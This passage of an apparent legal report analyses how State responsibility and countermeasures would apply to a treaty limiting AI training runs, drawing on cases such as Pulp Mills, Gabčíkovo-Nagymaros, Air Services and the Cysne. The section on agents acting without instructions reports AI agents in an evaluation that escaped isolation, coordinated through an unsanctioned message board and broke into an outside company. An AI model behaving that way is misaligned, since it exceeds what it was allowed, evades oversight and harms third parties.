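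A government that suspects a forbidden run might have shipping records for the chips, satellite images of the cooling plant and a former employee's account. These could show that a large cluster exists and is busy. They would be weaker evidence that the host government knew about the forbidden run, because the same chips would use roughly as much power when serving lawful customers.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a privately run mill on Uruguay's side of a river shared with Argentina. The Court explained that due diligence requires a State to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, which includes monitoring private operators. Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution, but the Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify Argentina about the project. An AI agreement could likewise require Parties to report large training runs in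 advance, since a missing report would be much easier to prove than careless supervision.

The International Court of Justice applied these ideas to private emitters in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion is not binding, but courts and governments are likely to give it weight. The Court said that a State may be responsible if it fails to adopt the laws and regulatory measures needed to limit private companies' emissions. The wrongful act is the State's own failure, so nobody has to attribute the companies' conduct to the State. An AI agreement that required Parties to regulate developers could work the same way.

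In interpreting the law of the sea, the Court also called the standard of due diligence for States "stringent" because of the risk of serious and irreversible harm. It agreed that riskier activities demand more care, and it took account of each State's means and capabilities. A government that accepted an AI treaty because it feared human extinction could hardly argue that light supervision was enough, though a poor country with one data centre might not need the same inspectorate as the United States.

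A complaining State would not have to show that the forbidden model harmed anyone. The Court confirmed that responsibility requires a wrongful act but not damage; damage matters only when a State claims reparation. When a breach occurs depends on the duty. A Party that fails to enact a law the treaty requires is in breach once the deadline passes. If a Party has the right law but monitors poorly, it would normally breach a duty to prevent forbidden training only when such training takes place.

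### A run hidden from a diligent regulator

Suppose that a company splits a forbidden run into jobs that look unrelated and files false reports. The regulator has a licensing system, trained inspectors and the power to stop work, but it does not detect the run in time. If the treaty requires only due diligence, the State has probably committed no breach, because its duty is one of conduct: it must make a proper effort but need not guarantee success. Once it discovers the run, it must act on what it knows, and deciding to ignore the evidence could be a breach.

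The complaining government would examine whether the monitoring was good enough. On the earlier assumptions about chip performance, a cluster of ten thousand H100s passes 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, in about 42 minutes. An automatic alert then would leave more than two days to stop the run before it reached the training limit, while monthly reports would arrive too late. A State with the technical means for automatic alerts might therefore fall short of due diligence if it relied on monthly reports, even if its staff read them carefully.

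The State could also be responsible if a provincial government that valued the laboratory's jobs and prestige warned it about inspections or helped it to falsify records. The province is an organ of the State, so its part in the concealment would count as the State's conduct, even if it broke national law. The State could not then defend itself by saying that the national regulator did not know about the breach.

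The State would be worse off if the treaty made it answerable for the result, but drafters would have to say so clearly. Parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must take all measures necessary to "ensure" that activities under their jurisdiction do not pollute other States, and the Court still treated this as a duty of due diligence. A promise "not to permit" forbidden training is also ambiguous, because a State that made every reasonable effort to find a hidden run can argue that it did not permit it.

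### The Outer Space Treaty as a model

The Commission's rules allow States to accept wider responsibility through a specific undertaking or guarantee. Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* of 1967 is a possible model. It makes States responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. It also requires the "appropriate" State to authorise private space activities and supervise them continuously.

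The article reflects a Cold War compromise. Law professor Jack Wright Nelson explains in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that the Soviet Union originally wanted to ban private space activity. It later proposed the language on State responsibility, which the United States accepted with a minor change. This allowed the United States to keep its private space companies while letting the Soviet Union hold the US government responsible for them.

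On the traditional reading, every State answers for its nationals' activities in space as if they were its own. UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, summarises the treaty in similar terms. Nelson describes a rival reading by Curtis Schmeichel and Steven Bartz, in which "national activities" covers only activities already attributable to the State. The State would then only have to authorise and supervise purely private missions. Nelson expects the two readings to give similar results in practice, since a State cannot lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids it to do, and poor supervision would itself be a breach. But if a developer hid a training run despite the State's careful supervision, the State would be responsible on the traditional reading and not on the rival one.

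An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by making each Party responsible for any public or private training on its territory that exceeds the limit, "even if the Party took all reasonable steps to prevent it". Other States would no longer need to prove what a ministry knew or ordered. But a careful government would be in breach if one company deceived it and exceeded the limit, and its other developers might suffer from other States' response. Some States might refuse to join on those terms.

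Under a compromise, a State would have duties if a developer hid a training run from it, but the run would not count as the State's own breach. The State might have to stop the training, delete the model and compensate States that suffered losses. The International Law Commission accepts that a State may owe compensation for lawful conduct, and that failing to pay it would be a breach. A government deceived by a company could avoid responsibility for a breach by carrying out these duties.

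A treaty can narrow the general rules of State responsibility as well as widen them, if its text shows that intention. In the climate opinion, the Court found that the Paris Agreement's compliance committee did not replace those rules, partly because it could not settle disputes or provide remedies. The Executive Council in the MIRI draft can find violations and order a Party to give up hardware, so a Party would have a better argument that the Council's procedure was meant to replace those rules. The draft would be clearer if it specified whether the general rules still apply.

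### A developer spread over three States

Companies can divide a project among countries in ways that make "the developer's State" hard to identify. Suppose that a developer registered in one State trains a forbidden model on chips in a second, and that its controlling owners are in a third. All three States are Parties, and no government ordered the run. Each State answers only for its own failure to prevent it:

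- *The host State*, where the chips are located, can inspect the data centre, cut its power and seize the machines. It has the most direct means of stopping the run and would probably face the strictest scrutiny.
- *The State of registration* can give the company orders and punish its directors. Whether it must police the company's work abroad depends on the treaty. A duty confined to a Party's territory would not cover this, but a duty that extends to its companies' activities abroad would.
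- *The owners' State* may know very little about the run. It might still breach a treaty duty to control funding or assistance, such as the ban on assistance in Article VIII of the MIRI draft, if it knew that the owners were paying for forbidden training and did not intervene.

A complaining State could bring a claim against the host State alone, because the Court considers that an injured State may separately invoke the responsibility of every State whose wrongful act contributed to the damage. If it brought several claims, it could not recover more than its loss in total. Any countermeasure against one of the three States would have to rest on that State's own breach.

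An AI treaty could make the host State and the State of registration jointly liable for a developer's breach, leaving them to divide the cost between themselves. The 1972 Liability Convention imposes joint liability on States that launch a space object together, including the State that procures the launch and the State whose territory is used.

Article 16 would apply if one government broke the treaty and another knowingly helped. Suppose the defence ministry of the State of registration ordered the training run, and the host State's government lent it a public data centre. The host State is responsible for its assistance if it knew the circumstances of the breach and if the training would also have been unlawful had the host State done it itself. A host State that has not joined the agreement and has no equivalent obligation is therefore not responsible under Article 16.

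Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough. The Commission's commentary in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act* refers to aid given "with a view to" the wrongful act, which suggests that the helper must intend to facilitate it. Even if the host State is responsible, it answers only for its assistance, not for the whole run. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court found no proof that Serbia had supplied aid knowing that genocide was planned, so it did not find Serbia complicit. A host government that suspected a forbidden run but did not know about it might likewise avoid responsibility under Article 16 and still breach its duty to prevent the run.

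Article 16 also concerns help from one State to another. If the training was purely private and no other State had committed a breach, a government that helped the developer would answer under its own treaty obligations, not under Article 16. A private cloud company renting out chips would not normally count as assistance by the host State, because the company's conduct is not the State's.

### AI agents that act without instructions

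All these rules start from the conduct of people or organisations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said in an incident report the same month that it had discovered the agents' likely role on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

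The Articles on State Responsibility contain no rule for such agents. One solution is to treat an agent as a tool of whoever operates it. Under that approach, if an army laboratory had run the evaluation, the attack would probably be the State's act, even though nobody ordered it. The State might object that Article 7 concerns officials and authorised bodies that exceed their powers, not malfunctioning software.

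Attribution is harder still when the operator is private. Even a government that had commissioned the evaluation could argue that the break-in escaped its control, since the Commission excludes conduct that was only incidental to an operation and escaped the State's direction. A complaining government could reply that an attack is not incidental to a test of the ability to attack. The same dispute would arise if an agent rented chips and started a forbidden training run on its own.

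The duty to prevent avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns what the government did about a known risk. In July, a government could plausibly have claimed it had no warning of an attack on this scale, but that excuse would be weaker after the August reports. If a regulator still allowed developers to test such agents without reliable isolation, and the agents then attacked another State's systems, the regulator's government might have to answer for that decision.

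## Conditions for a lawful countermeasure

Suppose a regulator knew about a forbidden training run and let it finish. Another government, which has promised by treaty to let AI chips through to the regulator's country (the host State), now wants to hold them back until the developer deletes the model. To justify this as a countermeasure, that government must meet the conditions in Articles 49 to 53 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The International Court of Justice (1997) applied several of these conditions in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute over dams on the Danube. The AI examples are again analogies.

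In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a system of locks on the Danube together. Hungary later abandoned most of its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia went ahead alone with a substitute known as Variant C. In October 1992 it dammed the river on its own territory and diverted 80 to 90 percent of the water into a canal that fed its power plant. Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia broke up, argued that the diversion was a justified countermeasure even if it was otherwise unlawful. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument because the diversion was disproportionate.

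### A breach that has already happened

A countermeasure must respond to a wrongful act that another State has already committed. Hungary's abandonment of the works met this condition. The Court also distinguished preparing a wrongful act from committing one. Czechoslovakia did nothing unlawful until it dammed the river in October 1992. Before then, it had only built structures on its own soil, which it could still have abandoned if the two sides had reached agreement.

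The same reasoning would let the exporting government draft its order and warn its chip companies before it had proof of a breach. But it would also protect the host State, which has not yet breached an agreement that only limits training while a developer there is still assembling chips and data for a forbidden run. If the run used a large cluster, a government that had to wait for training to start might have only about three days to respond. If the agreement also required States to report large runs in advance, a missing report would itself be a breach, and other Parties could respond before training began. Their response would have to be proportionate to the missing report, not to a finished model.

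The host State can still face countermeasures after a training run has finished. The International Law Commission allows countermeasures that seek reparation as well as those that seek an end to the breach, since otherwise a State could escape them by completing its wrongful act quickly. In an AI case, the most valuable reparation would probably be restitution, which would mean deleting the model and any copies. If the host State had done that and paid compensation, its refusal to apologise would hardly ever justify a countermeasure.

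### The risk of a mistake

The exporting government decides for itself whether a breach has occurred but bears the risk of being wrong. The tribunal in the 1978 *Air Services* arbitration said that each State "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards other States. The International Law Commission warns against reading this as an excuse for honest mistakes. The tribunal found an actual breach, and it did not decide that a sincere but mistaken belief would have been enough.

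If an exporting government stopped deliveries because of a satellite image of a busy cooling plant, and inspectors later established that the chips were serving lawful customers, the government would have broken the chip treaty without an excuse. It would have to resume deliveries and might owe compensation for the delay. The general law is therefore stricter about withholding chips than the MIRI draft is about sabotage, for which "credible evidence" is enough.

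A government with doubtful evidence could start with retorsion, such as withdrawing voluntary research funding, while it presses for an inspection, and save the chip embargo until the facts are clearer.

### Compliance, not punishment

The exporting government may withhold only what it owes to the responsible State, and only to make that State stop the breach and repair its effects. The developer is not a State, so it cannot be the legal target, even if the chips were meant for it. Whether the law protects other companies and countries affected by the measure is a separate question.

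The aim limits how an official can design the measure. If chips are withheld until the model is deleted and inspectors have confirmed it, the host State can end the measure by complying. A fixed five-year ban looks like punishment, even if the official meant it to discourage others, because compliance would not end it. Article 43 allows the complaining State to specify what the host State should do to end the breach. The host State does not have to accept those terms, because its duties come from the law and not from the complaining State, but clear terms would help to show that the measure had a lawful purpose.

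For the same reason, a State should choose reversible measures where it can. Chips held in a warehouse can be delivered later, but a cyber operation that wiped a national laboratory's research data could not be undone, and the International Law Commission says that irreparable damage may amount to punishment. The duty applies only "as far as possible", and it mainly concerns whether the State can resume the obligation it suspended. A developer that lost six months would never recover them, but the embargo could still qualify because deliveries could resume. The Court did not decide whether Variant C met this condition, since it had already found the measure disproportionate.

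### Demand, notice and urgent measures

Before it acts, the exporting government must call on the host State to comply. Czechoslovakia satisfied this requirement by asking Hungary many times to resume work. The demand need not be in writing. Article 52 also requires the government to offer negotiations and to notify the host State that it has decided to take countermeasures. It can do all this at nearly the same time. In a July 2001 draft, the International Law Commission (2001) added that the gap between notice and action "may be short", but it dropped this from the final text.

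Article 52 lets an injured State take urgent countermeasures "necessary to preserve its rights" before it gives notice or offers to negotiate, because even a short delay could be too long. The Commission had in mind a State that moves its money out of foreign banks as soon as it expects a freeze. The rights include the right to take countermeasures and the rights at stake in the dispute. In an AI case, the exporting government could argue that its right to have other Parties observe the training limit would be worth much less once the training run had finished.

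That argument would probably support holding a shipment at the port for a few days. It would be a weaker basis for cancelling the whole supply treaty, since the Commission's examples are temporary freezes and stay orders. The exception also does not waive the demand for compliance, so the government would still have to send one, perhaps in the message announcing the hold.

These procedural steps are less clearly binding on States than the requirement of a breach. In an opinion published by the International Court of Justice (1997), a judge in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* thought that some of the Commission's earlier draft rules on countermeasures might develop customary law, not merely record it. The UN General Assembly took note of the final Articles in December 2001, according to the ICRC's extract from the International Law Commission (2001) report, but did not turn them into a treaty. The United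 Kingdom has said since 2018 that a State need not always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. A government that skipped notice in an AI case could cite that position, but a government that gave notice would not have to defend the omission.

The exporting government must suspend a countermeasure only if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions. If the host State then ignores the court's orders, the government may resume the countermeasure. A complaint to the MIRI draft's Executive Council would probably not require suspension, because the Council is made up of States and the International Law Commission excludes political bodies, such as the UN Security Council, from this rule.

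### How severe the measure may be

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. This involves more than comparing financial losses. In *Air Services*, France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am move passengers to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States responded with an order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The order was economically harsher than the French refusal, but the tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate.

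The tribunal considered the principle at stake as well as the two airlines' losses. The United States had built its aviation policy on similar agreements with many countries, so tolerating the French refusal could have weakened its position elsewhere. Both measures also concerned air services on the same routes. The tribunal admitted it could make only a "very approximative" assessment, and one arbitrator, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about proportionality that the evidence could not resolve.

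In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate, and therefore not a lawful countermeasure, even though Hungary's breach was serious. Czechoslovakia had invested heavily in a project that it could not finish as planned. But by taking control of the river, it deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable share of a shared resource, and the diversion continued to affect the ecology of the Hungarian bank. Hungary had agreed to a diversion only as part of a joint project.

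An official could draw two lessons for AI. First, a response in the same field is easier to defend, though the law does not require the fields to match. Withholding chips after a forbidden training run therefore stands a better chance than suspending fishing rights. Second, the importance of a right can outweigh the money involved. If two Parties jointly own a supercomputer and one permits a forbidden run elsewhere, the other might lawfully stop that Party from submitting new jobs for a time. Taking over the whole machine for its own research would look much more like Variant C.

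Proportionality also depends on the host State's part in the breach. A ministry that ordered a run a hundred times above the limit commits a graver breach than a regulator that checked its logs too slowly. The combined effect of several measures must be proportionate as well, so a government cannot defend a chip embargo, an asset freeze and a flight ban by showing that each would have been acceptable alone.

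### Ending the measure

The exporting government must end the measure as soon as the host State has stopped the breach and made reparation. Compliance may be hard to establish when the breach involves a model. Inspectors can see in the data centre that a run has stopped, but a developer can copy the finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, onto drives that no inspector knows about. The embargo might never end if the exporting government could wait for absolute proof that no copy survived, but the demand for deletion would mean little if it had to accept the host State's word. The Articles do not specify how much proof of compliance a State may ask for, so it would help if an AI agreement named an inspector whose certificate settled the matter.

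### Whether a proportionate measure can deter

A proportionate countermeasure may not deter a government that expects the forbidden model to give it a decisive advantage. Under Article 51, proportionality depends on the injury, the gravity of the breach and the rights in question, not on what the offender expects to gain. A lawful countermeasure may therefore harm the offender less than the breach benefits it.

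The penalty needed to deter a government from a run falls as the chance of catching and stopping the run rises. Suppose a government expects to gain *G* if its run succeeds. With probability *q*, others detect the run and make the government give up the result, and it suffers a penalty *C*. If the government weighs only these factors, it will go ahead when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qC*, so *C* must exceed *G*(1 − *q*)/*q* to deter it. If the chance of being caught and stopped is 50 percent, the penalty must exceed the gain. At 90 percent, it need only exceed one ninth of the gain.

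Better detection can therefore partly substitute for a heavier penalty. The duty to end countermeasures weakens deterrence, because a government that is caught can shorten them by complying quickly. It might reasonably decide to try the training run and delete the model if anyone noticed.

Proportionality may allow stronger countermeasures than the objection assumes. If States limited training because they feared a model that could kill everyone, a large forbidden run would threaten a right of the greatest importance, and *Air Services* suggests that this counts alongside any measurable loss. A countermeasure can also work by denying the offender what it needs. A developer planning several years of larger runs may depend on foreign chips and spare parts, so withholding them could slow the programme however much its government values success.

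Neither answer helps much in the last days of a training run on chips that the developer already has. Countermeasures could plausibly deter hidden clusters, false reports and long programmes that depend on imports. They are unlikely to stop a government that believes it is three days from permanent superiority, however severe the embargo, because it would expect to be beyond anyone's reach afterwards. To cover this case, an agreement would need controls that work before the breach, such as inspections or the hardware keys discussed earlier.

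### What a countermeasure may never do

Some obligations remain in force however serious the breach. Article 50 bars countermeasures that affect:

- the duty not to threaten or use force;
- the protection of fundamental human rights;
- humanitarian rules that prohibit reprisals, such as those protecting prisoners of war;
- other peremptory norms, which are rules that States cannot set aside even by treaty;
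- dispute settlement procedures that apply between the two States;
- the inviolability of diplomats, consuls and their premises, archives and documents.

The ban on force means a government cannot justify an airstrike on a data centre as a countermeasure. It would need another legal basis, such as self-defence. Cyber operations are harder to classify because States disagree about when they amount to force. An operation that made chips overheat until they failed would be hard to describe as non-forcible. One that paused a training job for an hour might fall outside the ban, but it would still have to meet every other condition.

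The last two items on the list keep open the channels States use to settle disputes. A government could expel the host State's science attaché, which international law allows at any time, but it could not search the embassy's computers for a copy of the model. If the AI agreement had its own dispute procedure, the government would have to keep taking part in that procedure even if it thought the other side was lying.

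### Which States are injured

Only an injured State has an undisputed right to take countermeasures. Under a bilateral AI agreement, a breach by one State plainly injures the other. Injury is harder to establish under an agreement among many States, because a model that sits unused on a server may not have measurably harmed any Party.

Under Article 42 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a Party to a multilateral agreement can count as injured in two ways. The breach may specially affect that Party, for example if a developer used a forbidden model to attack its power grid. Or the breach may be of a kind that "radically" changes the position of all the other States "with respect to the further performance of the obligation". In that case every other Party is injured and may respond in its own right.

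The International Law Commission gives a disarmament treaty as an example of the second kind, because each State disarms on condition that the others do too. It adds that a breach may affect all Parties equally without causing any of them a loss that can be measured in money. They would still have a strong interest in ending the breach and restoring the earlier position.

A limit on training has the same structure if Parties accept it mainly to avoid a race. In Katzke and Futerman's model, holding back is the better choice only while the other State does the same. One Party's forbidden training run therefore removes the others' reason to keep to the limit, which is the situation Article 42 describes.

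The argument is less straightforward for those who share MIRI's view of the danger. If any superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, whoever built it, a second forbidden run would only add to the risk, so a sensible Party would keep to the limit even after another broke it. Its performance would then not depend on any other Party's. The Commission's commentary helps because it is slightly wider than the article and also covers a breach that radically affects the other States' "enjoyment of the rights" under the treaty. A Party can hardly enjoy a right to be safe from superintelligence while another Party is building one.

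But the Commission wanted the category to stay narrow, and not every breach of a disarmament treaty would fall within it. A training run far above the limit probably would, particularly if the host government had ordered or concealed it, but a late report or a hidden cluster of twenty chips probably would not. Runs just above 10²⁴ FLOP are the hardest to classify, since developers passed that scale years ago and one more such model would not upset the balance between States. A government might argue that the host State's tolerance of a small breach signalled larger ones to come, but it would need evidence.

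On the better view, a breach of an AI training limit therefore injures every Party if it involves a large training run or makes the whole limit unreliable. Drafters could remove most of the doubt by listing such breaches in the agreement.

### States that are not injured

A Party that is not injured can still make a claim under Article 48 if the obligation protects a collective interest of the group. It can demand that the breach stop, ask for assurances that it will not happen again, and seek reparation for the injured State or for those the obligation protects. The International Law Commission uses a nuclear-free-zone treaty as an example under both Article 42 and Article 48, so the type of treaty does not by itself determine whether a Party is injured. Much depends on how far the particular breach damages the treaty.

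In 2001 it was unresolved whether such a State may also take countermeasures. The Commission collected cases in which States had responded to wrongs done to others. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States and other Western countries suspended Polish and Soviet airlines' landing rights without following the suspension procedures in the relevant treaties. In 1986 the United States barred South African Airways flights over apartheid, contrary to the two countries' aviation agreement. European Community members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina in 1982, at Britain's request, after the invasion of the Falkland Islands.

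These cases support a right to act less clearly than they appear to, because governments did not always claim one. When Britain banned Yugoslav flights in 1998 without the year's notice its treaty required, it said that President Milošević had forfeited the right to it on "moral and political grounds". The Netherlands justified stopping treaty aid to Suriname in 1982 by arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The Commission found the practice sparse and limited to a few States. Article 54 therefore preserves any right to take "lawful measures" without deciding whether these include countermeasures.

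Governments have returned to the issue of collective countermeasures in statements about cyber operations, because a victim State may lack the skill to respond alone. Estonia's president said in 2019 that other States may take countermeasures in support of the one directly affected. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was open to this in limited circumstances. In 2023 Costa Rica accepted collective countermeasures at an injured State's request, or when the breach concerned an obligation owed to the international community as a whole. France rejected collective countermeasures in 2019, and Canada concluded in 2022 that there was not yet enough State practice to support them. More governments are on record in favour now than in 2001, but too few have taken a position either way to call the law settled.

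A small Party with no chip industry would have a similar problem after a breach of an AI agreement. It might be injured but have nothing useful to withhold, while the States that make chips or chipmaking machines could put pressure on the offender. If Article 42 treats every Party as injured, those States can act for themselves and the dispute over Article 54 does not arise. If the breach is too minor for every Party to count as injured, they would be safer using retorsion. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse new export licences for chipmaking machines without needing Article 54, provided it had not promised the offender those exports.

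### Answering one forbidden run with another

The most direct response to a forbidden training run would be to start one's own. A State's countermeasures need not be limited to the obligation that the other side broke, but a response under the same obligation is more likely to be considered proportionate. A government might therefore think that matching the offender's run is the legally safest option.

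A second training run would be one of the weakest countermeasures. It gives the first State no reason to stop and, on Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, a better reason to continue. It is also difficult to reverse, because the developer's staff keep what they have learned even if they delete the model. In a multilateral agreement, the second State would owe the same restraint to every other Party, but a countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the offender. Parties that had done nothing wrong could then treat the second State as another offender and respond to its run as well.

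The International Law Commission also argued in the July draft that if States could retaliate only in kind, the States that behaved worst would gain an advantage, because a decent State should not be allowed to copy their conduct. The Commission made the point more briefly in the final text, citing "good order and humanity". An AI agreement could remove any doubt by stating that no breach releases another Party from the training limit.

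### Suspending the agreement

A government that wanted to resume training might instead rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets States suspend treaty obligations in response to a material breach. A material breach is a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A suspended obligation does not apply during the suspension, whereas a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force and excuses a temporary failure to perform it.

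For treaties of the disarmament type, Article 60 allows any Party other than the offender to suspend the treaty with respect to itself towards all Parties, including those that have complied. The International Law Commission describes this as a right to terminate or suspend, but the Convention's text allows a single Party only to suspend. Terminating a multilateral treaty because of a breach requires the unanimous agreement of the other Parties.

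If an AI limit fell into this category, one large forbidden run could count as an injury to every other Party. Each could then press for compliance, but each could also stop observing the limit. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice observed that Czechoslovakia could have relied on Hungary's breach to end the treaty, but ending it would not have brought the project any nearer to completion. A government might likewise choose not to suspend an AI limit, because doing so would not remove the forbidden model.

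Suspension is more useful because it can be partial. The innocent Parties could agree unanimously to suspend the agreement's benefits for the offender, such as access to shared safety research, while still observing the training limit among themselves. The Convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency, so a Party that wanted to act during a three-day run would have to rely on that exception or on a countermeasure.

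### Special rules in the agreement

Most of these rules are defaults that, under Article 55, give way to special rules States have agreed on, if the special rules conflict with them or were plainly meant to replace them. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for instance, must get authorisation from its Dispute Settlement Body before they suspend trade concessions in response to another member's breach of WTO rules. The European Union's treaties set up their own enforcement system and exclude countermeasures between members for breaches of EU law.

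Parties probably keep their ordinary right to take countermeasures even if the MIRI draft's complaint procedure replaces some of the general rules. Under Article XII, a Party is expected to try trade and asset restrictions before sabotage or force, and those restrictions do not require a Council decision.

A future agreement could allow any Party to hold chip shipments as soon as it filed a complaint, provided an independent panel reviewed the hold within a week. It could also release Parties from liability for reasonable mistakes and set heavier penalties than Article 51 would allow, since each Party would have accepted them in advance. It could not authorise what a peremptory norm forbids, or excuse a Party for breaking a promise to a State that had never joined.

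## Protection of third States and uninvolved parties

Neither an agreement's own clauses nor the general law of countermeasures can excuse a Party for breaking a promise to an outsider. Suppose the exporting government stops sending chips to the responsible State, and companies in a neighbouring country run short because they bought some of those chips from the responsible State's dealers. Whether the neighbour has a legal complaint depends on what the exporting government had promised it.

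A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the responsible State, as the International Law Commission explains in its commentary to Article 49, reprinted in the United Nations' *Countermeasures*. An act that also breaks an obligation owed to a third State therefore remains wrongful towards that State. The third State could demand performance and compensation, and it might even take countermeasures of its own.

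The International Law Commission accepts that countermeasures may have incidental effects on others. If an injured State suspends transit rights, countries that trade along the route may suffer. If it suspends a trade agreement, companies may lose business or go bankrupt. Those affected cannot complain if they have "no individual rights in the matter". In its July 2001 draft, the Commission explained that third States in the transit example had no such rights unless the injured State had promised them that transit would continue. The Commission left this explanation out of the final text, but the rule seems to be the same.

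If nobody promised chips to the neighbour in the chip example, it has therefore lost only an interest. If it has a supply treaty with the exporting government, whether that government has broken the treaty depends on the wording. If the treaty promises direct deliveries, the government keeps that promise as long as it continues them, even though the neighbour has lost its other source. If the government also stops the direct deliveries because it fears that the neighbour will resell the chips to the responsible State, it breaks the treaty and cannot use the responsible State's conduct as an excuse.

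The US chip rule of November 2026 similarly targets Chinese companies by restricting shipments to five other countries. If the United States defended the rule as a countermeasure against China, the defence would cover only obligations owed to China. All five countries belong to the WTO, and if the rule broke trade commitments to them, the United States would need a different justification, most likely the essential security exception.

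An outsider can thus suffer a serious loss and have no remedy. Article 27 leaves open whether a State that relies on a countermeasure should compensate for material losses, but it does not give a claim to a company bankrupted by the countermeasure. An AI agreement could create a fund to compensate outsiders for such losses.

### The sinking of the *Cysne*

On 26 May 1915, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, the Portuguese steamer *Cysne* left Porto for Newport in Wales with a cargo of pit props, the timbers that support mine roofs. Two nights later a German submarine stopped the ship in the English Channel. The submarine's commander checked the ship's papers, gave the crew five minutes to leave, and sank the ship with dynamite. The crew drifted in open boats for ten hours before a French trawler picked them up. Portugal took the case to arbitration after the war, and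 the award of June 1930 appears in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1933).

A State at war could seize contraband (goods useful to its enemy's war effort) from neutral ships. The 1909 Declaration of London, a set of rules on naval warfare, let States add goods to the list of "absolute" contraband only if those goods were used exclusively for war. Pit props, the timbers that support mine roofs, plainly had a peaceful use when bound for a country full of coal mines. Germany put them on its list anyway in April 1915, and a German court relied on that list when it upheld the sinking of a ship carrying them.

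Germany did not deny before the arbitrators that it had departed from the Declaration. It argued that Britain and its allies had departed from it first, by treating protected goods such as rubber as contraband, and that the German list was a lawful reprisal.

The arbitrators agreed that a small submarine could not have escorted the *Cysne* to a German port, and that one State's breach can justify another's in response. But they held that a reprisal is lawful only against the State that broke the law first. Portugal had broken no rule, so Germany could not use the list against a Portuguese ship. The arbitrators conceded that a lawful reprisal might sometimes harm an innocent State's nationals, but the harm had to be indirect and unintended, and the acting State had to try to avoid or limit it.

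The harm to Portugal was hardly indirect. Germany could already capture British merchant ships as enemy property, so a longer contraband list was useful mainly against neutral ships. Stopping neutral trade was how the measure put pressure on Britain. Germany notified the Portuguese legation in Berlin four days after it issued the list, but this did not help its case. A warning does not take away an outsider's rights, even though it may give the outsider time to reduce its losses.

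The case concerned armed reprisals in wartime, which the law now treats separately from countermeasures. The Commission nevertheless applies the same principle to both. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice required a countermeasure to be directed against the State that committed the wrong. By analogy, a navy that seized a neutral country's ship for carrying chips to the responsible State could not justify the seizure as a response to the forbidden training run.

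### Mexico's tax on soft drinks

Deciding who counts as an outsider is harder when the people harmed are nationals of the responsible State. Mexico's dispute with the United States over sweeteners produced three arbitral awards on this question. According to the award in ICSID's *Archer Daniels Midland Company v. The United Mexican States* (2007), Mexico introduced a 20 percent tax from 1 January 2002 on soft drinks and syrups, and on services used to distribute the drinks. Drinks sweetened only with cane sugar were exempt. The tax mainly disadvantaged high fructose corn syrup, a maize sweetener that American-owned companies produced in Mexico or imported from the United States. Mexico repealed the tax five years later.

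Mexico said it was responding to two American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The United States had allegedly restricted imports of Mexican sugar and then blocked the appointment of the panel that would have heard Mexico's complaint.

#### The WTO ruling

The United States challenged the tax at the WTO, where a panel ruled against Mexico in October 2005. Mexico had defended the tax there under an exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade for measures needed "to secure compliance with laws or regulations", not as a countermeasure. It argued that such laws or regulations included American obligations under NAFTA.

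The European Communities, which took part as a third party, objected that this reading would let States take countermeasures without meeting the strict conditions that normally apply. They also noted that the tax applied to products from all countries, not only the United States.

The panel held that the exception concerns a State's enforcement of law at home. In support, it cited the Commission's Article 49, which allows an injured State to "induce" another State to comply but does not mention enforcement. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the conclusion in March 2006. A government that broke WTO rules to make another State observe an AI agreement would probably fail with the same argument, and would have to rely on the security exception or a special rule.

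#### Three claims by investors

American companies with syrup businesses in Mexico brought their own claims under Chapter Eleven of NAFTA, which protected investors from one member country in another. The claimants were Corn Products International, Cargill, and a joint venture of Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) and Tate & Lyle. Mexico asked for the Corn Products and ADM claims to be heard together. A tribunal refused in May 2005, according to ICSID, because the companies were "fierce competitors" and could not safely share their business secrets. Separate tribunals therefore ruled on the same tax and disagreed about whose rights it had infringed.

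Mexico argued that the tax was a lawful countermeasure against the United States, and that American investors could have no greater rights than their own government. That argument works only if a promise to protect investors is owed to their home State alone, because a countermeasure against a government does not excuse a breach of rights that investors hold themselves.

The ADM tribunal mostly agreed with Mexico on this point. Its majority held that the promises in Chapter Eleven were owed between States and that investors had only a procedural right to bring a claim, though one arbitrator, Arthur Rovine, disagreed. On the majority's view, a valid countermeasure would have defeated the claim, but the tribunal found that Mexico had enacted the tax to protect its sugar industry, not to make the United States comply. The tribunal also found the tax disproportionate, because Mexico could have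 put pressure on the United States without impairing the protection of investors.

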